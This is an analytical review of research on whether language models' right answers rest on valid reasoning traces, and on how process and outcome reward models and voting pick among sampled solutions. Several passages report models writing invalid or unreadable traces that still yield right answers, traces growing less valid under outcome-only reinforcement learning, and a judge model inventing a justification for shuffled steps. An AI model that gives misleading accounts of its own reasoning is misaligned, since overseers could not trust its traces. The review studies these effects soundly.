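The most alarming figures come from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), which covers 10,734 traces from three small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B). It reports that 50% to 69% of their right answers have flawed reasoning, depending on the model. In Advani's example, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes 80 × 0.2 = 12 and answers 12. The answer is right, but the factor should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

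Right answers do sometimes rest on wrong steps, but the rate in the study's own GSM8K results is hard to believe. It finds flawed reasoning behind 55% of the right answers, while the ProcessBench experts found it behind 3.5% on problems from the same collection, even though the ProcessBench models also included small ones.

Advani's study reports about sixteen times the rate of flawed traces that ProcessBench does, and its threshold for "flawed" doesn't explain the gap. Three language models scored each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A five-step trace with one step scored 0 and the rest scored 1 averages exactly 0.8, so it passes, but it would count as flawed under the ProcessBench rule. With the same step labels, Advani's rule would therefore flag fewer five-step traces than the ProcessBench rule.

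The main remaining explanation is error by the judges. They agreed with one another reasonably well (a kappa of 0.657), but the study doesn't compare their scores with human labels, and judges can agree in wrongly marking a sound step as flawed. If the judges wrongly gave 0 to one sound step in ten, about 34% of fully sound four-step traces would count as flawed, because a single 0 lowers a four-step trace's score to 0.75.

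Flags on wrong steps are least reliable in solutions with right answers, where real errors are rare and false alarms easily outnumber them. In the *EngTrace* study, only 7 of the 15 flags a model judge raised in such solutions were correct. For the best process reward model, about one flag in four was correct.

Different types of verifier also tend to make different mistakes. On flawed solutions, *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, found that prompted language models more often flag a step before the real error, while process reward models more often miss the error. Prompted models can also accept bad reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) shows a judge re-solving a problem, confirming the answer, and then giving full marks to a solution whose steps had been shuffled. In another example, the judge notes that the steps are in reverse order but gives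 a made-up justification for it.

So Advani's 50–69% is weak evidence about how often small models reason badly, at least in mathematics. The rate was highest, 68% on average, for questions that require combining facts from several documents. Small models may well make up facts on those questions, but confirming this would require human labels.

### Steps that the model takes back

The solutions in ProcessBench average five to nine steps. Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, write much longer traces and often revise earlier steps. In one such trace, a model calculates the mass of an ethoxy group, OCH₂CH₃. It writes "16 + 13 = 31?", then redoes the sum and gets 16 + 29 = 45, which is right. The first sum is wrong in two ways, but the model never uses it.

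A step verifier that looks for the earliest error would reject this trace, but that rule is a poor way to predict whether the answer is right. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how poor in *ReasoningFlow*. They turned 1,260 traces into graphs in which each node is a step and each edge shows how a later step uses an earlier one, for example as a premise, a correction or a plan. They used a language model to judge whether each reasoning step was correct, and could then follow the edges from a wrong step to see whether they led to a final answer.

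They looked at three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and found:

- 79.6% of the wrong steps never fed into a final answer.
- 6.0% fed into a right answer.
- 14.4% fed into a wrong answer.

These are shares of steps, so they don't compare directly with the shares of traces above. DeepSeek-R1 produced 2,928 wrong steps on 198 science questions, or about 15 per question. A verifier that rejected any trace with a wrong step would reject almost every trace, including most of those with right answers.

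Lee and colleagues read 30 of the unused errors by hand. In 40% of them the model had abandoned the approach, in 33% it had noticed and corrected the mistake, and in 10% it had rejected the assumption that the step depended on. Where a model explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of the replacements.

How often a wrong step still leads to a right answer also depends on the answer format. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model without long reasoning, made 55 wrong steps that fed into an answer on the mathematics problems, and only 3 of them led to a right one. On the science questions, which are multiple choice, 102 of 267 such steps did. Lee and colleagues think having few options makes it easier to reach the right answer despite an error.

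In a manual check of 153 steps that the judge had marked as wrong, 61% were clearly wrong, 19% somewhat wrong and 20% not wrong at all. The team also repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces with GPT-5.1 as the annotator. The share of wrong steps that went unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share leading to wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share leading to right answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The finding that most wrong steps go unused is therefore solid for these reasoning models, but how the remaining errors split between right and wrong answers depends on the annotator.

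### What a verifier should count as an error

Steps that the model later withdraws are a problem for every common labelling method. The ethoxy trace would fail under the rule that Yeadon and colleagues use for exploratory reasoning. Labels from sampled continuations are instead too lenient, because a false step gets a high score if the model usually corrects it later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this as a systematic bias and tries to correct it.

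To predict whether the answer is right, it makes more sense to work backwards from the answer and count a false step only if the answer depends on it, directly or through other steps. This excludes the wrong mass of 31 and anything the model derived from an approach it later gave up. Premises that a model adopts only to refute shouldn't count either, so a verifier is wrong to flag the false assumption in a proof by contradiction. Lee and colleagues found 161 such proofs in their traces.

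Someone who needs the reasoning itself to be right has reason to be stricter. A student who reads a false definition learns something false, even if the model never uses that definition. For this purpose, a false claim should count as an error unless the model openly retracts it. This is close to the definition of soundness used so far, which makes no exception for retracted claims.

Both rules require a verifier to track how the steps connect, and most verifiers don't. Lee and colleagues report that between 24% and 51% of the errors that current process reward models flag in these traces are plans or reflections, such as "let me double-check", which can't be true or false. Building the graphs is also expensive and imperfect. Annotating 1,260 traces cost about $2,600, and the best model's edges matched those of human annotators with an F1 score of only 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. If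 the graph lacks an edge, an error that the answer depends on can look harmless. This had happened in 10% of the 30 unused errors checked by hand.

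## Tasks where a program checks every step

Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct how the steps of a trace depend on one another, but synthetic tasks make this unnecessary. A program generates each problem, so it has every quantity and dependency and can check each step of a trace without an annotator. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends mechanical checks like this over judgements of whether a step looks plausible. However, the problems are artificial, and the models are usually small and trained from scratch on the task alone.

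### Counting organs in a salt marsh

iGSM is a generator of grade-school word problems modelled on GSM8K. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) introduced it and argued that small models trained on it learn to solve problems by true generalization, without memorizing templates. In September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used the same task to test whether right answers come with valid traces.

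In the running example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each marsh. The problem also gives the number of walruses in an estuary, which is irrelevant. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts.

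1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

This problem takes five operations, and the number of operations is the measure of difficulty. A program parses the model's trace and makes four checks:

- The trace defines every name before using it.
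- Each step uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes.
- The arithmetic is right.
- The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

A trace is valid if it passes all four checks. The check on inputs rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if the value is right. For example, if step 4 added the number of manatees per marsh to the number of ilea, the sum would still be 21 + 18, but the program would reject the step because the 21 should be the number of salivary glands.

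Validity in iGSM is slightly weaker than soundness, because the program doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. In one valid trace with a wrong answer, the last step uses the right six numbers but multiplies the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

### A model trained only on valid traces

The main model has 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. It trained on problems with up to 15 operations, always with a valid trace that contained no unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. The last two columns below follow from their counts:

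| Operations | Base accuracy | Right answers with an invalid trace | Valid traces with a right answer (precision) | Invalid traces with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 32% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 93.7% | 32% |

On problems within the training range, nearly every right answer comes with a valid trace. At 23 operations, almost a third of right answers come with an invalid trace, so a right answer becomes much weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get longer.

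A valid trace is still strong evidence of a right answer. At 23 operations, it raises the probability from 58% to 94%, while an invalid trace lowers it to 32%. In the earlier formula, a valid trace multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.4 at 15 operations and by about 11 at 23. Unlike a person or a language model, the program doesn't get worse at checking as problems get harder.

In Puduppully and colleagues' results, the share of right answers with a valid trace drops steadily as problems get longer. They write that the correlation between valid traces and right answers drops, but by their own counts the correlation coefficient is 0.59 at 15 operations, 0.69 at 20 and 0.62 at 23.

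#### How the answers survive

At 23 operations, 750 right answers have invalid traces. In 366 of these, the fault is visible from the trace alone, nearly always because the trace doesn't parse. For example, one trace uses U when it has defined only u. None of the 366 contains an arithmetic error.

The other 384 traces look fine until someone compares them with the problem. In 377 of them, a step uses the wrong inputs:

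- In 234, the wrong input had the same value as the right one, or gave the same result.
- In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value fed into the answer, which still came out right.
- In 4, the model never used the wrong value again.

In one of the 20, the error really does cancel out. The model calculates that a national park has 15 animals, when the correct number is 6. The next quantity is 5 more than the number of animals, and the answer is 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the number of animals, so the answer is still 45, or 22 modulo 23.

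These counts are a reason not to apply the 31.6% to other tasks. Values in iGSM run only from 0 to 22, and about 15% of the answers are 0, so a wrong input does less harm than in most mathematics.

The model is also weaker than the original ones. *Physics of Language Models* reported that 76.8% of answers at 23 operations were right and had a valid trace, compared with 39.7% here. Therefore, at most 23.2% of the original model's right answers could have had invalid traces.

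The increase with length is more reliable. In three training runs, 29–32% of right answers at 23 operations had invalid traces, although the runs' accuracy differed by about ten points. One of the runs trained for twice as long, which made little difference.

Longer training did help when Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025, *The Kinetics of Reasoning*) trained similar models to compare and sort items by their attributes. Right answers with wrong traces were most common midway through training and then became rarer. The tests used unfamiliar items in problems of a familiar size, and models may adapt to these more easily than to longer problems.

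### A useful trace can be invalid

A trace is *useful* if writing it makes the model more likely to answer correctly. It is *valid* if its steps correctly derive the answer. To separate usefulness from validity, Puduppully and colleagues trained the same kind of model on damaged traces, each followed by the right answer.

For the *shuffled* traces, they took the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences and put all the words and symbols in them in random order. For the *swapped* traces, they gave each problem the intact trace of another problem. They also trained a model on valid but *padded* traces, which work out every quantity in the problem whether or not the question needs it. The table gives the share of right answers:

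| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Padded | 98.9% | 86.5% | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The shuffled rows are the best evidence that a useful trace can be invalid. With 10% or 30% of the sentences shuffled, none of the model's traces is valid. Yet at 10% the model is as accurate as the clean model, and at 30% it still gets 75% right at 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model that writes no trace.

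The model learns to write a scrambled block followed by normal sentences. The block alone makes the whole trace invalid, but it isn't meaningless. In one example, it contains the correct values 13 and 22, which later steps use. The model seems to have done the early calculations and written the results in a form that neither a person nor the program can follow.

The swapped traces didn't help the model. Within the training range, it gets 82% of problems right while writing about unrelated things, but the model with no trace gets 88%. Most of the test problems in that range are short, and a model can solve short problems without writing anything down. At 20 operations and beyond, the swapped model scores barely above the 15% or so it would get by always answering 0.

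When a model computes only what the question needs, this may reflect its training data more than any planning. *Physics of Language Models* took the behavior as a sign of planning, but its models had trained only on traces without unnecessary steps. The model trained on padded traces writes solutions free of unnecessary steps only 40% of the time at 15 operations, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. Even the clean model sometimes does unnecessary work when the researchers keep the text of a problem and ask about a different quantity. Nearly all of that work was needed for the original question.

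### Search traces in mazes

The iGSM study follows an earlier maze study, where swapped traces did far better. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps an open list of cells it could explore next. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal, closes it, and adds its neighbours to the list. Each line of a trace records one cell being added or closed.

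A program replays the trace and rejects it if it enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or breaks another rule of the search. The final path must also match the one the search found. A path counts as correct if it reaches the goal legally, even if it isn't the shortest.

The model trained on mazes without loops found a correct path in 79.9% of such mazes, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. For a second model, trained and tested on grids with randomly placed walls, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. As in iGSM, traces are less often valid on longer problems. A model trained on fewer examples produced valid traces for 87.9% of its correct paths within the training range, but for only 51.8% on the longest searches.

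Across all five kinds of test maze, the first model found a right path 43% of the time, but figures from Valmeekam and colleagues imply that about 98% of its valid traces ended in one. They still conclude that trace validity doesn't reliably predict a right path, since otherwise every right path would have a valid trace. That doesn't follow, because right paths with invalid traces show only that the check raises false alarms. Whether a valid trace predicts a right path depends on how many valid traces end in wrong paths.

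Part of that 98% comes from the check itself, which counts a trace as valid only if it matches the path. About 8% of the model's traces followed the rules of the search but didn't match the path. If the program had accepted those traces too, and all of their paths were wrong, precision would still be about 82%.

#### When the traces belong to another maze

Here, training on swapped traces greatly improved accuracy. On mazes without loops, the swapped model found a right path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained without traces. None of the swapped model's traces was valid, yet on grids with random walls it found a right path 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the correct-trace model. A repeat with a different random start gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

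Irrelevant text can therefore be useful, at least in this task, possibly because the extra tokens give the model room for computation that it doesn't write down. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) notes that meaningless filler tokens can sometimes replace the content of reasoning. Longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence, which may be why swapped traces fail on them.

Reinforcement learning then made the second model more accurate but its traces less valid. On grids with random walls, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The traces of the model trained on mazes without loops stayed about as valid as before. So training on outcomes sometimes makes traces less valid.

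Valmeekam and colleagues got the opposite result with a larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, using mazes without loops and traces in plain English. Training on correct traces beat training on swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, by 99.3% to 76.6% on one of them. Training on answers alone also beat training on swapped traces on four of the five. The researchers describe these results as broadly consistent with their main findings, but the results are evidence against the idea that the content of a trace doesn't matter.

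### Questions about a text

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained models on questions with two-step traces. One question asks which other employer Morus Hasratyan had while working at Haigazian University in 1965–66. The first step classifies the question as "during", because it asks about a job he held during that period. The second picks out the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the researchers replaced the category and the fact with wrong ones but kept the right answer.

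They used three datasets: CoTemp (questions about overlapping dates), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reading comprehension). The table gives the share of right answers:

| Dataset and model | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
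| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.5% |

Training on incorrect traces works clearly better than training on correct ones only for the two small models on CoTemp. For Qwen on bAbI, the advantage is only three questions. Correct traces work better on MARCO, for Llama on bAbI and for the larger model on CoTemp. In five of the seven rows, training on answers alone works better than training on correct traces, so these questions mostly don't need a trace and are a poor test of whether the trace's content matters.

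The paper also reports that correct traces are not reliably correlated with correct answers, and led to them for only 28% of test problems. Some of the figures behind this are hard to interpret. For example, the paper says the small Llama model gave a correct trace and then a wrong answer in up to 94.76% of MARCO samples. That can't be a share of all samples, because the model picked out the right passage in only 21.4% of them.

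The paper's statistical test found no significant association between correct traces and right answers, but it covered only the models trained on incorrect traces. Those models had learned to put wrong steps before right answers, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary models. The paper also treats the result as proof that there is no association, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that.

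### Whether to read traces as reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". Their main evidence is the maze and question-answering studies. They say there is little evidence that this text leads to the answer in any logical sense, and that a readable trace creates false confidence. In one experiment they cite, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. They also cite work in which a model improved after training on traces full of wrong mathematical operations.

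Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that traces don't need to have a meaning people can interpret, not that they never do. They exclude tool calls from this claim, since those have to be in a form the receiving program can process. They advise verifying the answer itself instead of judging it by its trace.

The warning about trust is well founded, as is the claim that a trace can be useful without being valid. But the data are also consistent with a substantial counterargument.

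The content of a trace matters when a problem needs many steps. On the longest iGSM problems, the model trained on valid but padded traces gets 69% right, and the model trained on clean traces gets 58%. The models trained on swapped traces or no traces get about 17%. Pengmei and colleagues found an even sharper contrast on chains of lookups, such as from a person to an employer to a city to a country. Their model got every chain right with traces and none without them, when tested on people and places it hadn't seen in such chains.

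A model may also have done useful computation even when its trace is invalid. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge this, and the correct values inside their scrambled blocks illustrate it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) is sceptical of traces in general but accepts that they can be part of the reasoning when a task requires explicit intermediate computation.

A valid trace was a good predictor of a right answer in both iGSM and the mazes. Verifying the answer instead of the steps is sensible when there is an answer key, but proofs and some other problems don't have one.

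Correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer if the trace leaves out the hardest part. Pengmei and colleagues also trained a model to list the items that meet each of two conditions and then name the one item on both lists. On unfamiliar items, 93% of its intermediate steps were right, but only 1% of its answers were. The model could write the lists but couldn't find the item they shared, and the trace had no written step for finding it.

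### From small models to large ones

Small models trained from scratch can show that a behavior is possible. The clean iGSM model was trained only on valid traces, and nothing rewarded it for hiding its reasoning, yet it still produced many invalid traces on longer problems. So bad training data can't be the whole explanation for invalid traces in larger models.

The experiments can't show how often this happens in large models, which know far more before they see a task and can often correct themselves. Content may matter more in 8-billion-parameter models, since both models of that size did better with correct traces than with damaged ones. But two models are weak evidence, and they may have seen similar problems in earlier training.

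Large models sometimes reach right answers through bad steps in formal tasks. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a logic problem that GPT-3.5-Turbo answers correctly even though two of its steps contain unsupported information and a third contradicts the premises. The most direct way to measure how often this happens is to give large models tasks whose steps a program can check.

Large models write free-form text, which a program can't check directly. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, collected traces from large open models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle. They used fixed rules and a language model to extract claims such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and the puzzle program checked whether each claim was true. A language model also worked out which claims depended on which, and the team inspected samples of its work by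 hand. The program's check of each claim is exact, but the language model can miss a claim, misread one or link it to the wrong premise.

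## Picking among sampled answers with step scores and answer scores

Researchers can directly test whether checking the steps leads to more right answers by having a verifier pick one of several sampled solutions and grading only that solution's final answer. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics problems with an answer key.

### Why majority voting is the baseline

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 7. Majority voting picks 12 without checking the reasoning. This usually works because correct solutions give the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to give different answers. It fails when many samples make the same mistake. If the right answer here is 15, voting gets it wrong, but a verifier that gives one of the 15s its highest score gets it right.

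A verifier that only matches voting adds nothing to accuracy, and voting needs no training or second model. No verifier can pick a right answer if none of the samples is right. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model answer each problem in seven test sets eight times. On average, voting gave the right answer to 66.2% of problems, and at least one of the eight samples was right for 74.7%. Even a perfect verifier could therefore gain only 8.5 percentage points over voting.

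Weighted voting combines the two approaches. If solution $i$ ends in answer $a_i$ and has score $r_i$, the winning answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r_i.$$

If the three answers of 12 score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the two answers of 15 score 0.9 and 0.6, then 15 wins with a total of 1.5 to 0.7. Both kinds of voting need short answers that a program can match, so neither works for proofs. Best-of-N doesn't need to match answers, so it can be used for proofs too.

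### Turning step scores into one score

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives each solution one score, but a process reward model (PRM) gives one per step, and someone has to decide how to combine them. The choice can change the winner. Here are two invented solutions, A with ten steps and B with three:

| Rule | A: every step scores 0.95 | B: steps score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.98 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
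| Product | 0.60 | 0.62 | B |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.98 | B |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.86 | A |

Multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions. Taking the minimum doesn't, but one step wrongly scored low can give a good solution a low score. With the average, one fatal error in a long solution barely lowers the score. Using the last step's score makes sense only if it reflects all the earlier steps.

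Lightman and colleagues compared the product and the minimum, each with "neutral" steps counted either as right or as wrong. The product with neutral steps counted as right did best.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the best rule for combining step scores depends on the labels used to train the PRM. If the labels come from sampled continuations, each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, so it already accounts for the earlier steps. If that chance stays at 0.5 throughout a five-step solution, multiplying the scores gives 0.03, which is much too low. They recommend the last score for these PRMs, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a model acting as judge.

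Their own results support this only in part. Four of the PRMs they tested were trained on labels made with the Math-Shepherd sampling method, and the last score was the best rule for only one of the four. Most of the last score's shortfall comes from one test set, MMLU STEM. Without it, the last score is the best rule for three of the four. The choice of rule typically changes a PRM's average by about a point, which is as large as many of the differences between verifiers, so small leads in this literature don't mean much.

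### Grade-school problems, where answer labels nearly suffice

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of step labels and answer labels. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the worked solutions in GSM8K, sampled 96 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems, and picked one per problem by weighted voting. They also had people label the steps of 200 solutions with right answers per method to measure *trace error*, the share of such solutions with at least one wrong step.

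| How the team picked | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models clearly beat voting, but they differ from each other by only about nine problems. The trace error rates are even noisier, because the PRM's rate is 0.5% if both raters have to object to a step and 6.5% if one is enough.

The two reward models probably performed so similarly because they had learned mostly the same things. The team had only 9,856 step labels, on 1,560 solutions, compared with answer labels on 96 solutions per training problem. They therefore started training the PRM from the finished ORM, which had already learned from the answer labels. This makes the experiment more a test of adding a small number of step labels to answer labels than a comparison of the two.

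The ORM's predictions matched human step labels more often (85% of the time) than the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Part of the reason may be that answer labels mark every step of a wrong solution as wrong, including good steps before the mistake, and a later mistake can't be predicted from those steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the result was similar for the last step alone. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally, but they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

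Trace error depended much more on how the model writing the solutions was trained. Another version learned without the worked solutions, apart from five examples in its prompt, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. When an ORM picked among its solutions, 16.6% of its answers were wrong, which is not much worse than the others, but its trace error was 12.4%. One trace contains the nonsensical sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", although the multiplication is right. Trace error fell to 5.5% when the ORM replaced the answer key during training. But a version that was first trained on the worked solutions had a trace error of just 3.7%, even after reinforcement learning on answers alone. So rewarding only answers seems to do the most harm when nothing else has taught the model to write proper steps.

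Scores can also be used to decide when not to answer. When the team withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest PRM scores, 2.7% of the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% of all answers. However, about 59% of the withheld answers were right.

### Harder problems and many more labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a much clearer result in 2023. They used models based on GPT-4, about 80 times as many step labels, and the harder problems in MATH. They sampled 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems. The PRM picked a right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting.

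The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. A larger pool is more likely to include a rare right answer, but also a convincing wrong one, so the verifier's quality matters more. The PRM regularly picked right answers that the generator (the model writing the solutions) reached in only a few percent of its attempts, and voting almost never picks answers that rare.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the labels. The ORM learned from about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. The PRM learned from solutions that the team had mostly chosen because they fooled an earlier version of it, and only 14% of the labelled solutions had right answers. To get a fair comparison, the team trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions and let the large PRM stand in for the human annotators. The small models differed only in their labels:

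- whether the final answer matched the key
- whether the large PRM judged the whole solution correct
- what the large PRM said about each step

When picking among 500 samples, reward models trained on step labels did best at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Training on the large process reward model's (PRM's) labels for whole solutions came second, ahead of training on labels from checking the final answer against the answer key.

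The second result suggests why the findings on GSM8K and MATH differ. An answer key marks a flawed solution as correct if its answer is right, and a reward model trained on these labels learns the same mistake. In ProcessBench, 18.8% of the solutions with right answers had a wrong step on MATH, compared with 3.5% on GSM8K. Answer labels are therefore nearly as good as step labels on GSM8K and noticeably worse on MATH. Step labels also beat the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions, so their advantage comes partly from showing where a solution went wrong.

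Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind mainly to the amount of step supervision. In their own data, a small number of step labels gave similar results to a large number of answer labels, as Uesato and colleagues had found. Choosing which solutions to label also helped. In small-scale experiments, concentrating on convincing wrong answers made each label as useful as about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. All of these comparisons are per solution and don't account for answer labels being cheaper.

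The advantage of step labels also held on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which the models can't have memorized. With 100 samples per question, the PRM was right on 72.9%, the ORM on 63.8% and voting on 61.3%. On the 45 calculus questions, the ORM was right on 68.9%, compared with 80.0% for voting. Even so, OpenAI said at the time that nobody knew how far the result would apply beyond mathematics.

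### Checking each step against its own premises

Ling and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to check its own traces instead of using a reward model. When asked to judge each trace as a whole, it approved nearly all of them, accepting 97% of sound traces and catching only 7% of flawed ones, for an average accuracy of 52%.

The team suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the verifier. They had the model write in a format they call Natural Program, in which it first makes a numbered list of the facts in the question and then cites the facts and earlier steps that each step uses. The verifier reads one step at a time, with only the premises that step cites. With this change, it accepted 85% of sound traces and caught 54% of flawed ones, which raised its average accuracy to 69%.

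Most of the gain comes from cutting down the premises. Checking one step at a time with all the premises in view gave 57% accuracy. The worked example in the prompt also helps, as accuracy was only 53% without it. The method caught just 6% of the flawed traces on Last Letters, a task where the model joins the last letters of several words and each step depends on all the steps before it.

To pick an answer, Ling and colleagues sampled ten traces per problem, threw out any trace with a failed step, and took a vote among the rest. Final-answer accuracy fell slightly. They say a major reason is that the filter removed traces that had flawed steps but correct answers. In one example problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculates 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cites only the second fact, so the step fails the check.

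An error like that doesn't affect the answer. A filter can improve a vote only if it removes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and rejecting traces for bad citations doesn't help with that. The filter also leaves fewer traces to vote, and a vote among four or five is noisier than one among ten. Toh, Ghosal and Poria, in *Not All Votes Count!*, filter on something closer to the answer. They translate each solution into a Python program and, before the vote, discard any solution that disagrees with its program's output. According to the paper's title, this improves on plain voting.

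Ling and colleagues say they aimed for rigorous reasoning rather than the highest possible score. Their system can output "unknown" if no trace passes the check. A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable to someone who needs sound steps. But a verifier that accepts 46% of flawed traces doesn't ensure that the steps are sound. If half of the traces are flawed, about a third of the ones it accepts will be too.

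### The PRM that found the most errors picked slightly worse

Zhang and colleagues trained two process reward models the common way, with step labels from sampled continuations, and found that this didn't work very well. They used the product of the step scores to pick from eight samples. The two models averaged 65.5% and 64.4%, and one trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues averaged 64.9%. All three scored below voting, which reached 66.2%.

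They then compared three sources of labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, acted as the judge.

| Source of step labels | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (860,000 solutions) | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model as judge (the same solutions) | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (264,000 examples) | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order on ProcessBench is the reverse of the order at picking answers. The ProcessBench order is better supported, because the gap there is 16 points. The gap in picking answers is only one point, and more than two-thirds of it comes from a single test set, Minerva Math.

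The team first points to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps. Best-of-N gives full credit for picking one, so a PRM can lose points for correctly scoring it low, and PRMs that miss such flaws look better than they are. The team tested how well PRMs find these flaws, using the ProcessBench solutions with right answers and wrong steps. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of them. One trained on Math-Shepherd labels did so in 3.8%, and no other published PRM exceeded 28%. The drift towards judging the answer, mentioned earlier, was also large. In four published PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

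This explains part of the result, but a perfect step verifier would lose points this way only on problems where none of the eight solutions has both sound steps and a right answer. The PRMs probably also lost to voting because they made many mistakes and because picking the single highest-scoring solution ignores how often an answer comes up. Uesato and colleagues gained about a point by using weighted voting instead, which is more than the 0.7 points by which the best of the first PRMs trailed voting.

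#### The consensus filter

To get better labels, Zhang and colleagues labelled each solution twice, once by sampling continuations and once with the judge. They kept the roughly 40% of solutions where both methods put the first error at the same step. A PRM trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on the full set with the sampling labels, and about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. Filtering barely changed how well the PRM picked among sampled answers.

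The final PRMs used this filter on a larger scale, and the team released them in two sizes:

| Generator and number of samples | Voting | 7B PRM | 72B PRM | 72B ORM | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, 8 samples | 66.2% | 67.6% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 74.7% |
| 72B model, 8 samples | 70.2% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| 7B model, 64 samples (a different mix of tests) | 56.3% | 56.1% | 59.2% | 60.5% | 76.3% |

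In the first row, the 7B PRM beats voting on all seven test sets. The two PRMs also score 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, higher than any other PRM the team tested. So a PRM can get better at both finding errors and picking answers.

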